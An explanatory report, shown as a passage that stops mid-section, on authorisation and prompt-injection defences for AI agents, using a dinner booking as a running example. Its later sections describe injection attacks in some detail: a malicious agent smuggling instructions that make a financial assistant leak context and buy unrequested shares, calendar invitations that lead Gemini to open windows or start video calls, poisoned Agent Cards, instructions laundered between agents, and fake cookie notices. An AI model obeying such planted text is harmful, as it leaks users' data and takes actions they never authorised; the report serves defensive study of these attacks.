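MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If a thief copies the token of Ines's assistant from a log at 18:03, he can make bookings as the assistant until the token expires at 18:10.

Binding a token to a key prevents a thief from using it. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the assistant's public key into the token, and the assistant signs fresh data with the matching private key for each request. A thief who steals the token can't produce that signature without the private key.

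*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, adds a precaution against prompt injection. Keys and credentials stay in a wallet, a separate program that the language model can't read. The model can request a signature from the wallet, but an injected instruction can't make the model reveal a key that was never in its context.

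A token can also separate the user from the agent. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, includes an example of a token with one field for the user and another for the agent acting for her. Adapted to the dinner, with a helper agent at work for the assistant, those fields would be:

```
{
  "sub": "ines",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper",
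    "act": { "sub": "ines-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority is being used. The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the job on. An impersonating agent would present only the first line. With all three, the platform can log who did what, apply a stricter policy to agents than to people, or block the helper without affecting Ines's own login.

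### A delegation chain for the dinner

Each grant in the chain has to contain its own restrictions, because the list of names doesn't limit what the helper may do. At 18:00 Ines allows the assistant to make one booking at Lume within ten minutes, with a deposit of at most 40 euros. At 18:02 the assistant asks a helper agent to look for free tables, which requires much less authority.

| | Ines to the assistant | Assistant to the helper |
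|---|---|---|
| Actions | read free tables, book, pay | read free tables |
| Merchant | Lume | Lume |
| Bookings | at most 1 | 0 |
| Deposit | at most 40 euros | 0 |
| Expires | 18:10 | 18:05 |

Ines signs the first grant with her key, and the assistant signs the second with its own. The helper presents both grants when it contacts the platform. The platform checks the two signatures, confirms that the assistant that signed the second grant is the one named in the first, and compares the grants line by line. Every line of the second grant is at least as strict as the matching line of the first. Passing on fewer rights than one received is called attenuation.

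At 18:03 the helper retrieves the list of free tables for Friday. At 18:04 it tries to book one, perhaps because a web page it read contained an injected instruction, and the platform refuses. By 18:06 it can no longer retrieve the list. If the assistant had tried to give the helper a deposit limit of 60 euros, the platform would have rejected the chain, because the assistant's own limit was 40 euros.

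Subramanian and Sengupta describe the same scheme for a holiday. A user gives a budget of 5,000 dollars to a coordinating agent, which gives 1,500 of it to a flight agent. They note that each field of business has to define what counts as a narrower permission. This is easy for sums of money and expiry times, but somebody would have to decide whether permission to book "a set menu" falls within permission to book "a table".

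Comparing each grant with the one above it also doesn't limit the total. If the coordinator gave four agents 1,500 dollars each, every grant would pass, and together they could spend 6,000. Ines's limit of one booking has the same problem, because the token doesn't change when the assistant uses it, so the platform has to record that the booking has been used. Limits on quantity therefore need somebody to keep count, and if the agents shop at different places, that person or service has to see all the purchases.

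The platform may also want to know where the helper came from. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes that a registry sign a template for each agent, listing the scopes the agent may have and whether it may start other agents. Each new agent would get a certificate linked to the certificate of the agent that started it. The paper is an individual internet draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted as a standard.

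### How macaroons add restrictions

Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, allow attenuation without public-key signatures. They use HMAC, which computes a short value from a secret key and a text. Nobody can compute the value for a new text without the key, or work out the key from the value.

After Ines consents, the platform creates a token identifier and uses its own secret key *K* to compute a first value. It then adds her restrictions one at a time, using each value as the key for the next:

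```
sig_0 = HMAC(K,     "token-7315")
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, "merchant = Lume")
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, "bookings <= 1")
sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, "deposit <= 40 EUR")
sig_4 = HMAC(sig_3, "time < 18:10")
```

The assistant receives the identifier, the four restrictions and *sig_4*, but none of the earlier values. To prepare a token for the helper, it continues the calculation by itself:

```
sig_5 = HMAC(sig_4, "action = read tables")
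sig_6 = HMAC(sig_5, "time < 18:05")
```

The agent sends the helper the identifier, all six restrictions and *sig_6*. When the helper uses the token, the platform starts from *K*, repeats all seven calculations and compares the final value with the one the helper presented. If they match, the platform checks the request against every restriction.

To remove the last restriction, the helper would have to present *sig_5*, the key used in the final step, which it can't work out from *sig_6*. To change the deposit limit to 400 euros, it would need *sig_2* and would have to recalculate the signatures from there. It can add a looser restriction, such as "time < 20:00", but this has no effect because the platform enforces all the restrictions together, including the 18:05 limit.

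The assistant can do all this without contacting the platform, and the calculations are very fast. But only someone with *K* can check the result, and a macaroon is a bearer token unless one of its restrictions requires a signature from a particular key.

A more basic problem is that the limit on the deposit doesn't protect Ines from Lume, which both receives the payment and enforces the limit. Lume's platform has *K*, so it could issue itself a token with any limit.

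### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has other parties check the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires the checks to run in ordinary program code, even when a merchant or payment company uses a language model to communicate.

The protocol uses two signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. A Payment Mandate shows the company that provides the payment credential, such as a card issuer or wallet, that the agent may pay for them. Each can be open, which means it contains only limits, or closed, which means it refers to one particular purchase. (AP2's older overview has three types, including an "Intent Mandate".)

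If Ines doesn't want to wait for the final price, the dinner goes like this.

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates: one table at Lume, and at most 40 euros to Lume. Both contain the assistant's public key and expire after ten minutes.
2. A "trusted surface" shows them to Ines and obtains her signature. This is a screen that ordinary code controls. AP2 forbids running it with a language model, so an injected instruction can't change what she sees there.
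3. The assistant chooses a table. Lume sends back a checkout, signed with its own key, for Friday at 20:00 with a deposit of 40 euros.
4. The assistant creates two closed mandates containing a hash of that checkout and signs them.
5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with Ines's open one. If the sum and the payee fit, it releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. Lume checks the hash against the checkout it sent, and the checkout against Ines's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. Both return signed receipts.

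If Lume asks for 400 euros, the credential provider refuses at step 5. If someone swaps in a different checkout after the assistant has signed, the hash no longer matches. If Ines prefers to see the final terms, she can sign the closed mandates herself at the end.

To stop an agent from using the same open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. This rule is weaker than the others because it relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker. The credential provider is well placed to enforce the rule, since it sees each payment and could keep count.

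AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes a mandate on to another agent, so the helper in the example couldn't pay. The protocol is also still new. Lumar's *AP2* reports that it was donated in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, and was in early pilots in July.

### Deciding who may contact the assistant

Ines also has to decide who may start a conversation with her assistant. If Lume's agent writes on Friday afternoon to move the booking by half an hour, she would want that message to arrive, but not messages from every agent that finds her address.

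*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which users set such rules themselves. A central service, the Provider, verifies that each user is a real person and keeps a register of users and their agents. Ines writes a contact policy for each of her agents. Each rule in the policy has a pattern that matches certain other agents and a budget of contact keys for them. One rule might allow Lume's booking agent five keys. If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies. In the paper's example, a company's agents generally get 25 keys, but its calendar agents get only 10, and one named calendar agent gets 15.

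When Ines registers her assistant, it creates a stock of one-time key pairs, keeps the private keys and gives the public keys to the Provider. To contact the assistant, Lume's agent sends a request to the Provider, which checks the policy, hands over one public key and reduces the budget by one. The two agents then use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret. If the one-time private key is *x* and Lume's private key is *y*, the public keys are *g^x* and *g^y* (modulo a large prime), and each side can compute *g^(xy)*.

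The assistant uses a key derived from this secret to encrypt an access token for Lume's agent. The token contains an issue time, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests, and the public key of Lume's agent. From then on the agents communicate directly, and the assistant checks the token on every request. If another agent steals the token, that agent's public key won't match the one in the token.

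The maximum number of requests, *Q*, determines how often an agent has to go back to the Provider. For *m* requests, the added time is

```
(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉
```

where the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds for the cryptography. Suppose the round trip takes 150 milliseconds and Lume's agent sends 100 requests. With *Q* = 10 it needs ten keys, which adds 1.57 seconds in total. With *Q* = 50 it needs two and the delay drops to about 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who takes over Lume's agent could then send up to 50 requests on one token.

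The language models took far longer than the protocol. With the two agents and the Provider each on a different continent, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, an overhead of less than 0.6% in every case. The agents finished all their tasks, which were scheduling a meeting, filing an expense report and writing a blog post together.

The researchers also tried eight attacks, including expired tokens, tokens stolen from another agent, and contact without permission. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, an agent with a valid token could communicate until the token expired. SAGA doesn't check the content of messages, so if Lume's agent has permission to write, the contact policy won't stop it from asking for Ines's date of birth.

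SAGA also depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that an attacker who takes over parts of the Provider can register users without checking who they are, extract private data, or let forbidden agents through. The paper's strongest remedy has many copies of the Provider vote on each operation, but it handled the most common requests at only about 1% of the original rate. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original speed, and having a few agents send it test requests kept about 85%. These two methods detect most kinds of misbehaviour after it has happened, so a forbidden agent might reach Ines's assistant before anyone noticed.

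### Turning a sentence into permissions

All these schemes need precise limits, but Ines gave her phone instructions in ordinary language. "Dinner for four on Friday" translates fairly well into a date and a number of guests, but "somewhere quiet, not too expensive" doesn't translate well into precise limits. OAuth scopes aren't that detailed anyway, since one like `bookings:write` covers any table on any day.

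In a separate 2025 paper on authenticated delegation, South and colleagues proposed to have software translate the user's instruction into structured permissions, which she reviews before an OAuth-style token goes to the agent. Verifiable credentials would let other parties check the agent and its authority. Syros and colleagues, who describe the proposal, point out that nobody had implemented and evaluated it. The review step is important because the translation can go wrong. If the software leaves out "Friday" and Ines doesn't notice, she will sign a permission that is valid for the wrong day. AP2 has the same dependence, since the assistant drafts the mandates and the protocol doesn't specify how it works out what the user wants. (A later section looks at how carefully people read such requests.)

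Task-based access control is meant to tie permissions to a job instead of an agent. AGNTCY describes an existing version in which an administrator lists the tools an agent may call and marks some as needing approval. The system checks these rules at every call, so a change takes effect immediately. However, the permission is still a standing one, so an agent that may call the booking tool for Friday's dinner may also call it next month.

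A2A makes it harder to authorise a single task, because its messages have no field for the requested operation. Lume's agent receives ordinary text, such as "a table for four, please", and has to infer whether this is a question or a booking. An MCP call, by contrast, names the tool, so a rule can refer to it. A2A lets an agent pause a task and request authorisation, and the request can travel back through a chain of agents to a person. But the protocol deliberately doesn't define what the person's answer covers, how long it lasts, or how to withdraw it.

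AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the assistant declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the assistant's existing permissions, since a misled assistant might declare anything. AGNTCY also sketches a token that is tied to one task and lists the permitted actions and resources, but it doesn't issue such tokens yet. Even that token couldn't enforce the user's original instruction, because a server can check whether a request is a booking at Lume but can't reliably check whether the booking serves the user's aim of a pleasant evening.

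*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises similar questions about how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent could convey the intent of an action. NIST published the paper for comment in February and plans a practical guide based on existing standards such as OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. The paper covers only agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it wouldn't cover Ines's assistant dealing with an unfamiliar restaurant. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses, and NIST has scheduled a talk on its next steps for 10 November 2026.

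### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose Ines changes her mind at 18:02, just after the assistant engages the helper. If the platform checks tokens without contacting anyone, her decision doesn't reach it, so the helper can still read tables until 18:05 and the assistant can still book until 18:10. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver checks everything offline.

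They prefer that the platform check each token with an online service before acting. The platform has to check every grant in the chain, because the helper's own grant may look valid even after Ines has cancelled the assistant's. This adds a network trip each time, which they think is usually acceptable. It surely is for a restaurant booking, but the delay would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. The checks would also reveal to the service when and where Ines's agents use their permissions.

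If the online service is down, the platform must either accept a token that Ines may have cancelled or refuse one that is probably good. Under Trujillo's draft, the platform always refuses. This rule is safer for payments, but it lets an attacker who can disable the service stop every booking.

Macaroons make it simple to revoke every token derived from a single permission. All the tokens derived from Ines's permission start with the same identifier, "token-7315", so the platform can stop both the assistant and the helper by adding that identifier to a revocation list. Stopping only the helper is harder, because the platform must recognise the helper's token by its added restrictions.

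Short expiry times reduce the need for revocation. If a token expires after ten minutes, a missed cancellation leaves it usable for ten minutes at most. But an assistant that watches for a free table over several days needs either a longer permission or repeated renewals. If it can renew without asking Ines, a short expiry protects her only as long as someone can block the renewals. Revocation also can't undo a booking, so if the assistant has already paid, Ines needs a refund.

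### Responsibility for a valid but unwanted payment

Suppose Ines's mandate allowed one booking at Lume for up to 40 euros but didn't specify a day. The stranger's calendar invitation contains a note that the dinner has moved to Thursday. The assistant acts on the note and books a table for Thursday. The key is correct, the token is valid and the amount is within the limit, but Ines has no table on Friday.

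In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts would show that Ines approved the limits, that the assistant's key signed the Thursday checkout, and that Lume charged what it had quoted. This is better than a password login, where the platform might not know an agent was involved. But the records wouldn't include the note in the calendar, so they couldn't show why the assistant chose Thursday.

Lume seems to have done nothing wrong. Ines could argue that the assistant's maker is responsible for software that follows strangers' instructions, and the maker could reply that she signed a mandate without a date. The AP2 specification does not cover how to handle disputes, so the outcome would depend on contracts, the payment company's rules and consumer law.

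Stronger proof may also make things worse for Ines. Subramanian and Sengupta want to ensure that whoever issues a token cannot later deny issuing it, which protects a payment company from customers who change their minds. The same proof counts against a customer who approved a badly drafted mandate without reading it closely. A more precise mandate would have helped Ines, because AP2's rules would have required Lume to reject the Thursday booking if the mandate had contained Friday's date.

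## When a genuine sender passes on a hostile instruction

Signatures and mandates let Ines's assistant check who sent a message and what the sender may do. They don't protect the assistant's model from the text of the message. If Lume's agent is dishonest or someone has taken it over, its messages will still carry a valid signature. An honest sender can also relay a stranger's words, as a calendar does when it returns the title of an invitation. In either case, the assistant can receive a prompt injection in a message that passes every check.

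### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. An A2A task can take several turns because the remote agent may ask questions before delivering the result. A malicious remote agent can use those turns to send instructions, then deliver the result as normal.

Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant, which worked for the user, and a malicious research assistant. The user asked about her investments and then requested a briefing on AI market news, which the financial assistant delegated to the research assistant. In one demonstration, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its conversation with the user, its standing instructions and a description of its tools. Its log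 has 17 entries between the request and the finished briefing. In the other demonstration, the research assistant presented some extra steps as part of the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The briefing arrived as expected, and an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the briefing.

Unit 42 reports no success rate and hasn't seen the attack in real use. It also belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks. But the ConVerse tests of seven models, described earlier, suggest the problem is not limited to one badly built assistant.

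The report includes no reply from Google or the Linux Foundation, and Unit 42 says it found no vulnerability in A2A itself. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a Palo Alto Networks guide to the protocol that credits a coordination team at Google, also attributes the risks to how developers implement and use it. That is fair because A2A delivered every message correctly, but it leaves the assistant's developers to solve the problem.

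Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards to keep out impostors, but acknowledges that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It also proposes "context grounding", in which the assistant records the purpose of the conversation at the start, compares each incoming message with it, and ends the session if the other agent strays too far. This might catch a restaurant's agent that asks about Ines's investments, but would probably miss one that asks for her date of birth to offer a birthday dessert. Unit 42 doesn't report any tests of the method.

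An Agent Card can carry an injection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes systems that put the text of each card into a model's context so the model can decide which agent gets a task. An instruction hidden in a card can then lead the model to send the user's data to an attacker. A signature doesn't prevent this if Lume's own agent published the instruction. Unit 42 adds that a remote agent can earn trust with a harmless card and change it later.

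### Calendar invitations that opened the windows

The remote agent in Unit 42's demonstrations was malicious, but in the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues, every program worked as its makers intended. The researchers tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, in the phone app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted text in invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what was on the calendar that week.

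The paper covers 14 scenarios. In its demonstrations, the assistant deleted appointments, opened the windows of a flat, switched on the boiler, started a video call that showed the user to the attacker, and sent meeting titles to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps, such as the video call, worked only on Android.

Gemini's design should have prevented some of this. A central model gives jobs to separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. These agents can't start one another and don't share their contexts. But the calendar agent has to return its results to the central model, and those results included the planted text. The text took effect later in the conversation, when the central model called the home agent. The home agent therefore received the command to open the windows from the only component allowed to give it commands.

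Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment standard from the car industry and rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, though their own list shows ten of 14, which is 71%. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they are high mainly because an attacker needs only a laptop and the victim's email address. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the victim's settings, since Google Calendar can hide invitations from unknown senders until the victim responds.

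*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares prompt injections with the stages of ordinary malware, classifies the video call as spyware. The attacker has no way to send new commands, but the invitation stays in the calendar, so the planted text sometimes becomes active again when the user asks about her events.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop a fix. In a June statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them. Google said it had since added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected text. It tested these measures internally.

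Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences, similar but not identical to Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assume that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors and several months.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Classifiers and similar filters probably do not make attacks that difficult. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences, including special prompts, extra training for the model, and detectors that screen incoming text. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

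The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed plenty of computing time. One of their methods has a language model propose a text, scores how close it came to the goal, and uses the score to produce better versions. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

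Some of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and about 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data. Two of the defences emphasise the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step that the user's own task required, so reminding the model of the task did not help.

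These figures show that a determined attacker can get past the defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary scammer would succeed. A filter can still help against the bulk calendar spam described earlier. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas Google combines several. But people in the competition succeeded without a cluster of processors, so the assumptions behind the lower risk ratings for Gemini look optimistic.

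### Planning before reading

Another approach is to assume that any text a model reads may mislead it, and to design the system so that this does little harm. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one with tools that never receives untrusted text and one without tools that processes it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is a detailed version of this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which would handle the dinner as follows.

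1. The planning model receives Ines's request and a description of the tools. From these alone, it writes a short program for the whole errand.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It stores the results of tools in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of text, the interpreter gives that text to the reading model, which can only return an answer.
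4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a set of rules.

The program might look like this:

```
events = read_calendar("Friday evening")
free   = reader("Is the evening free? yes/no", events)
if free == "yes":
    offer   = ask_lume("Table for four, Friday evening?")
    time    = reader("Time of the table", offer)
    deposit = reader("Deposit in euros", offer)
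    pay("Lume", deposit)
    add_event("Friday", time, "Dinner at Lume")
```

The stranger's invitation ends up in `events`. It may well fool the reading model, but the program has no line that forwards messages or opens windows, so the invitation can't cause either. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can affect which branch the program takes but can't add a new step. The rules check the values. The interpreter knows that `deposit` came from Lume, so a rule could refuse any deposit from outside that exceeds Ines's 40 euros.

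*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. If a sandbox lets an assistant send email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can block that email because it checks where the contents of each call came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove how information flows. It recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

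CaMeL's records can also omit a reply's influence on a value, as Peters-Gill and colleagues report, citing work by Garby and colleagues. Suppose the program sets `seat = "indoors"` and changes it to "terrace" only if Lume's reply mentions sunshine. If the reply doesn't mention sunshine, `seat` stays "indoors" and the interpreter still marks it as trusted, although Lume's reply determined the outcome.

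### Information-flow labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, base it on labels. Each piece of data has a label with two parts: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result takes the more restrictive value for each part:

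```
trusted = trusted_1 AND trusted_2
readers = readers_1 ∩ readers_2
```

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists may read the result. For the dinner, the labels could be:

| Data | Trusted | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's request | yes | anyone |
| Friday's calendar, including the stranger's invitation | no | Ines |
| Lume's reply | no | Ines, Lume |
| Anything based on all three | no | Ines |

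Code outside the model then enforces two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision rests on trusted data. It may send data only to people permitted to read it.

Under these rules, an ordinary assistant could not even request a table for Ines's dinner after reading the calendar. Its whole context would become untrusted and readable only by Ines, and every later action would inherit that label. FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the context.

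1. The calendar's label is stricter than that of the context, so FIDES stores the calendar in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model has a separate model without tools read the variable and report whether Friday evening is free. FIDES restricts the answer to "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model looks at the answer. Strictly speaking, the answer is untrusted and private, but one word can't carry an instruction and reveals very little, so the rules can make an exception for it.
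4. The assistant asks Lume for a table for four on Friday evening. All the details come from Ines's request, so the rules allow it.
5. Lume's reply goes into another variable, and the separate model extracts the time and the deposit.
6. The assistant pays. Ines's request determined that there would be a payment and that Lume would receive it. Only the amount comes from Lume, and the designer can allow this up to 40 euros.

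Now suppose the planning model opens the full calendar, which FIDES allows, and the stranger's text causes it to try to send Ines's appointments to Lume. The context is now untrusted, and Lume isn't a permitted reader, so the message breaks both rules and FIDES blocks it. A sandbox would have let the message through because the channel to Lume has to stay open. But FIDES would now block the deposit too, because the model would be making the payment after reading untrusted text, so Ines wouldn't get her table.

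The labels don't cover everything others can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If Friday is taken and the assistant asks for Saturday instead, Lume can guess that Ines has plans on Friday. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak, because preventing it would mean banning almost every visible action after the assistant has read something private.

### Injections that pass between protected agents

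Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when an agent protected by CaMeL delegates work to others with the same protection. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

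The database agent and the coordinating agent kept the planted text away from their planning models, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. An agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so the notification agent's planning model read the planted text as part of a trusted request and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

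They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the requests agents can handle, any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted text is vulnerable for some user request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can pass to tools but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels. If Ines's assistant used a helper to manage her calendar, the instruction would be "add an event with the attached details", and Lume's text would be in the attachment.

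Multi-CaMeL works for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from only one other. Ines's assistant and Lume's agent work for different people, a case Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future research. Even if A2A messages carried labels, the assistant would have no good reason to believe a label Lume attached to its own text. The cautious choice is to treat everything Lume sends as untrusted data.

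### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o, using the attack that had worked best against that model and excluding cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with its rules. The best filter-like defence, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, let through 20.

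The rules reduced the number of tasks that the agents completed. These are the completion rates for GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than adding rules to an ordinary agent, except on travel tasks, where the rules rarely interfere and GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

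The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A phone maker would have to label Ines's data without knowing which type the next attack will use.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested newer models in 2026. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model:

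| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 may still need such protection despite its results here, because the attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that this kind of test is misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues also point to a large public competition in 2026 in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's figure may be low because the model was often unable to carry out the attacker's task, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

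CaMeL also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, though generally by less for the strongest models. The completion rate also fell on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered it by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

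The best comparison of token use comes from agents that operate a computer's screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the planning model at every step. The difference would probably be smaller on AgentDojo, where CaMeL's programs make about five tool calls, compared with 41 on OSWorld.

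### Wrong values and unforeseen steps

These designs control which actions an assistant takes, but an attacker can still influence the content of a permitted action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reading model produce an empty summary, which the assistant then sends to the right person. The stranger could similarly send Ines an invitation for an invented event on Friday evening. The reading model would report that Friday is taken, which is correct as far as it can tell, and the assistant would not book a table. No rule would stop this, because the program allows for the possibility that Ines is busy.

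A rule that accepted only trusted values would prevent such errors, but it would also stop the agent from using the time and deposit in Lume's reply. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking data, so their score of zero doesn't cover this kind of harm.

Plans made in advance also fail when the right next step depends on what the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because it can't distinguish a legitimate instruction in a file from an injected one. Ines would have the same problem if she told her assistant to follow whatever instructions were in Lume's confirmation.

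Peters-Gill and colleagues found a less obvious version of this failure. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program that had called it continued anyway. The program for Ines's dinner has the same weakness. If Lume is full on Friday and offers Thursday instead, the program will pay the deposit and enter the dinner under Friday. The program could check the date first, but the planning model would have to include that check before Lume replies.

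### Agents that operate a screen

Labels work best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as "send email" or "pay". An agent that operates a computer through its display mostly clicks at positions on the screen, and a click at the same position could accept a cookie notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the rules about data and kept only the separation between planning and reading.

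The planning model writes its plan in advance as a long program. At each step, the program has the reading model describe the screen, checks that the description matches the expected screen, and then clicks or types. About half of the plan consists of alternatives that go unused in any one run. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the version with separate planning and reading models completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The second figure applies only if somebody can tell which of the five attempts worked, and it isn't safe to assume that when an attempt might spend money.

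An attacker can still steer the agent into a branch that the program already contains. In one test by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, but this caught only some versions of the fake notice. They also had a second model check the first, but it couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also obstructing ordinary tasks. Advertisers would have a reason to use this trick, since it could bring agents, and their users' money, to their product pages.

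## Confining agents on personal computers and in browsers

If a fake cookie notice or a stranger's invitation misleads the model, the damage depends on what the assistant's program can reach, which on a personal computer is usually everything its user can reach. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as does any PowerShell or Python script an agent runs. An assistant that may need only one folder can therefore also open tax returns, saved browser logins, and the keys to other computers.

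Suppose Ines handles the dinner on her Windows laptop. Her Dinner folder holds the guest list, the booking confirmation and a subfolder named Medical, which contains a doctor's letter about one guest's allergies. The assistant needs the Dinner folder, Lume's website and the site that takes the deposit, but not the letter.

### How the operating system checks each request

A sandbox policy for this errand could look like this, in simplified form:

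```
read and write:   C:\Users\Ines\Dinner
deny:             C:\Users\Ines\Dinner\Medical
permitted sites:  lume.example, pay.example
anything else:    refuse
```

The policy takes effect as follows.

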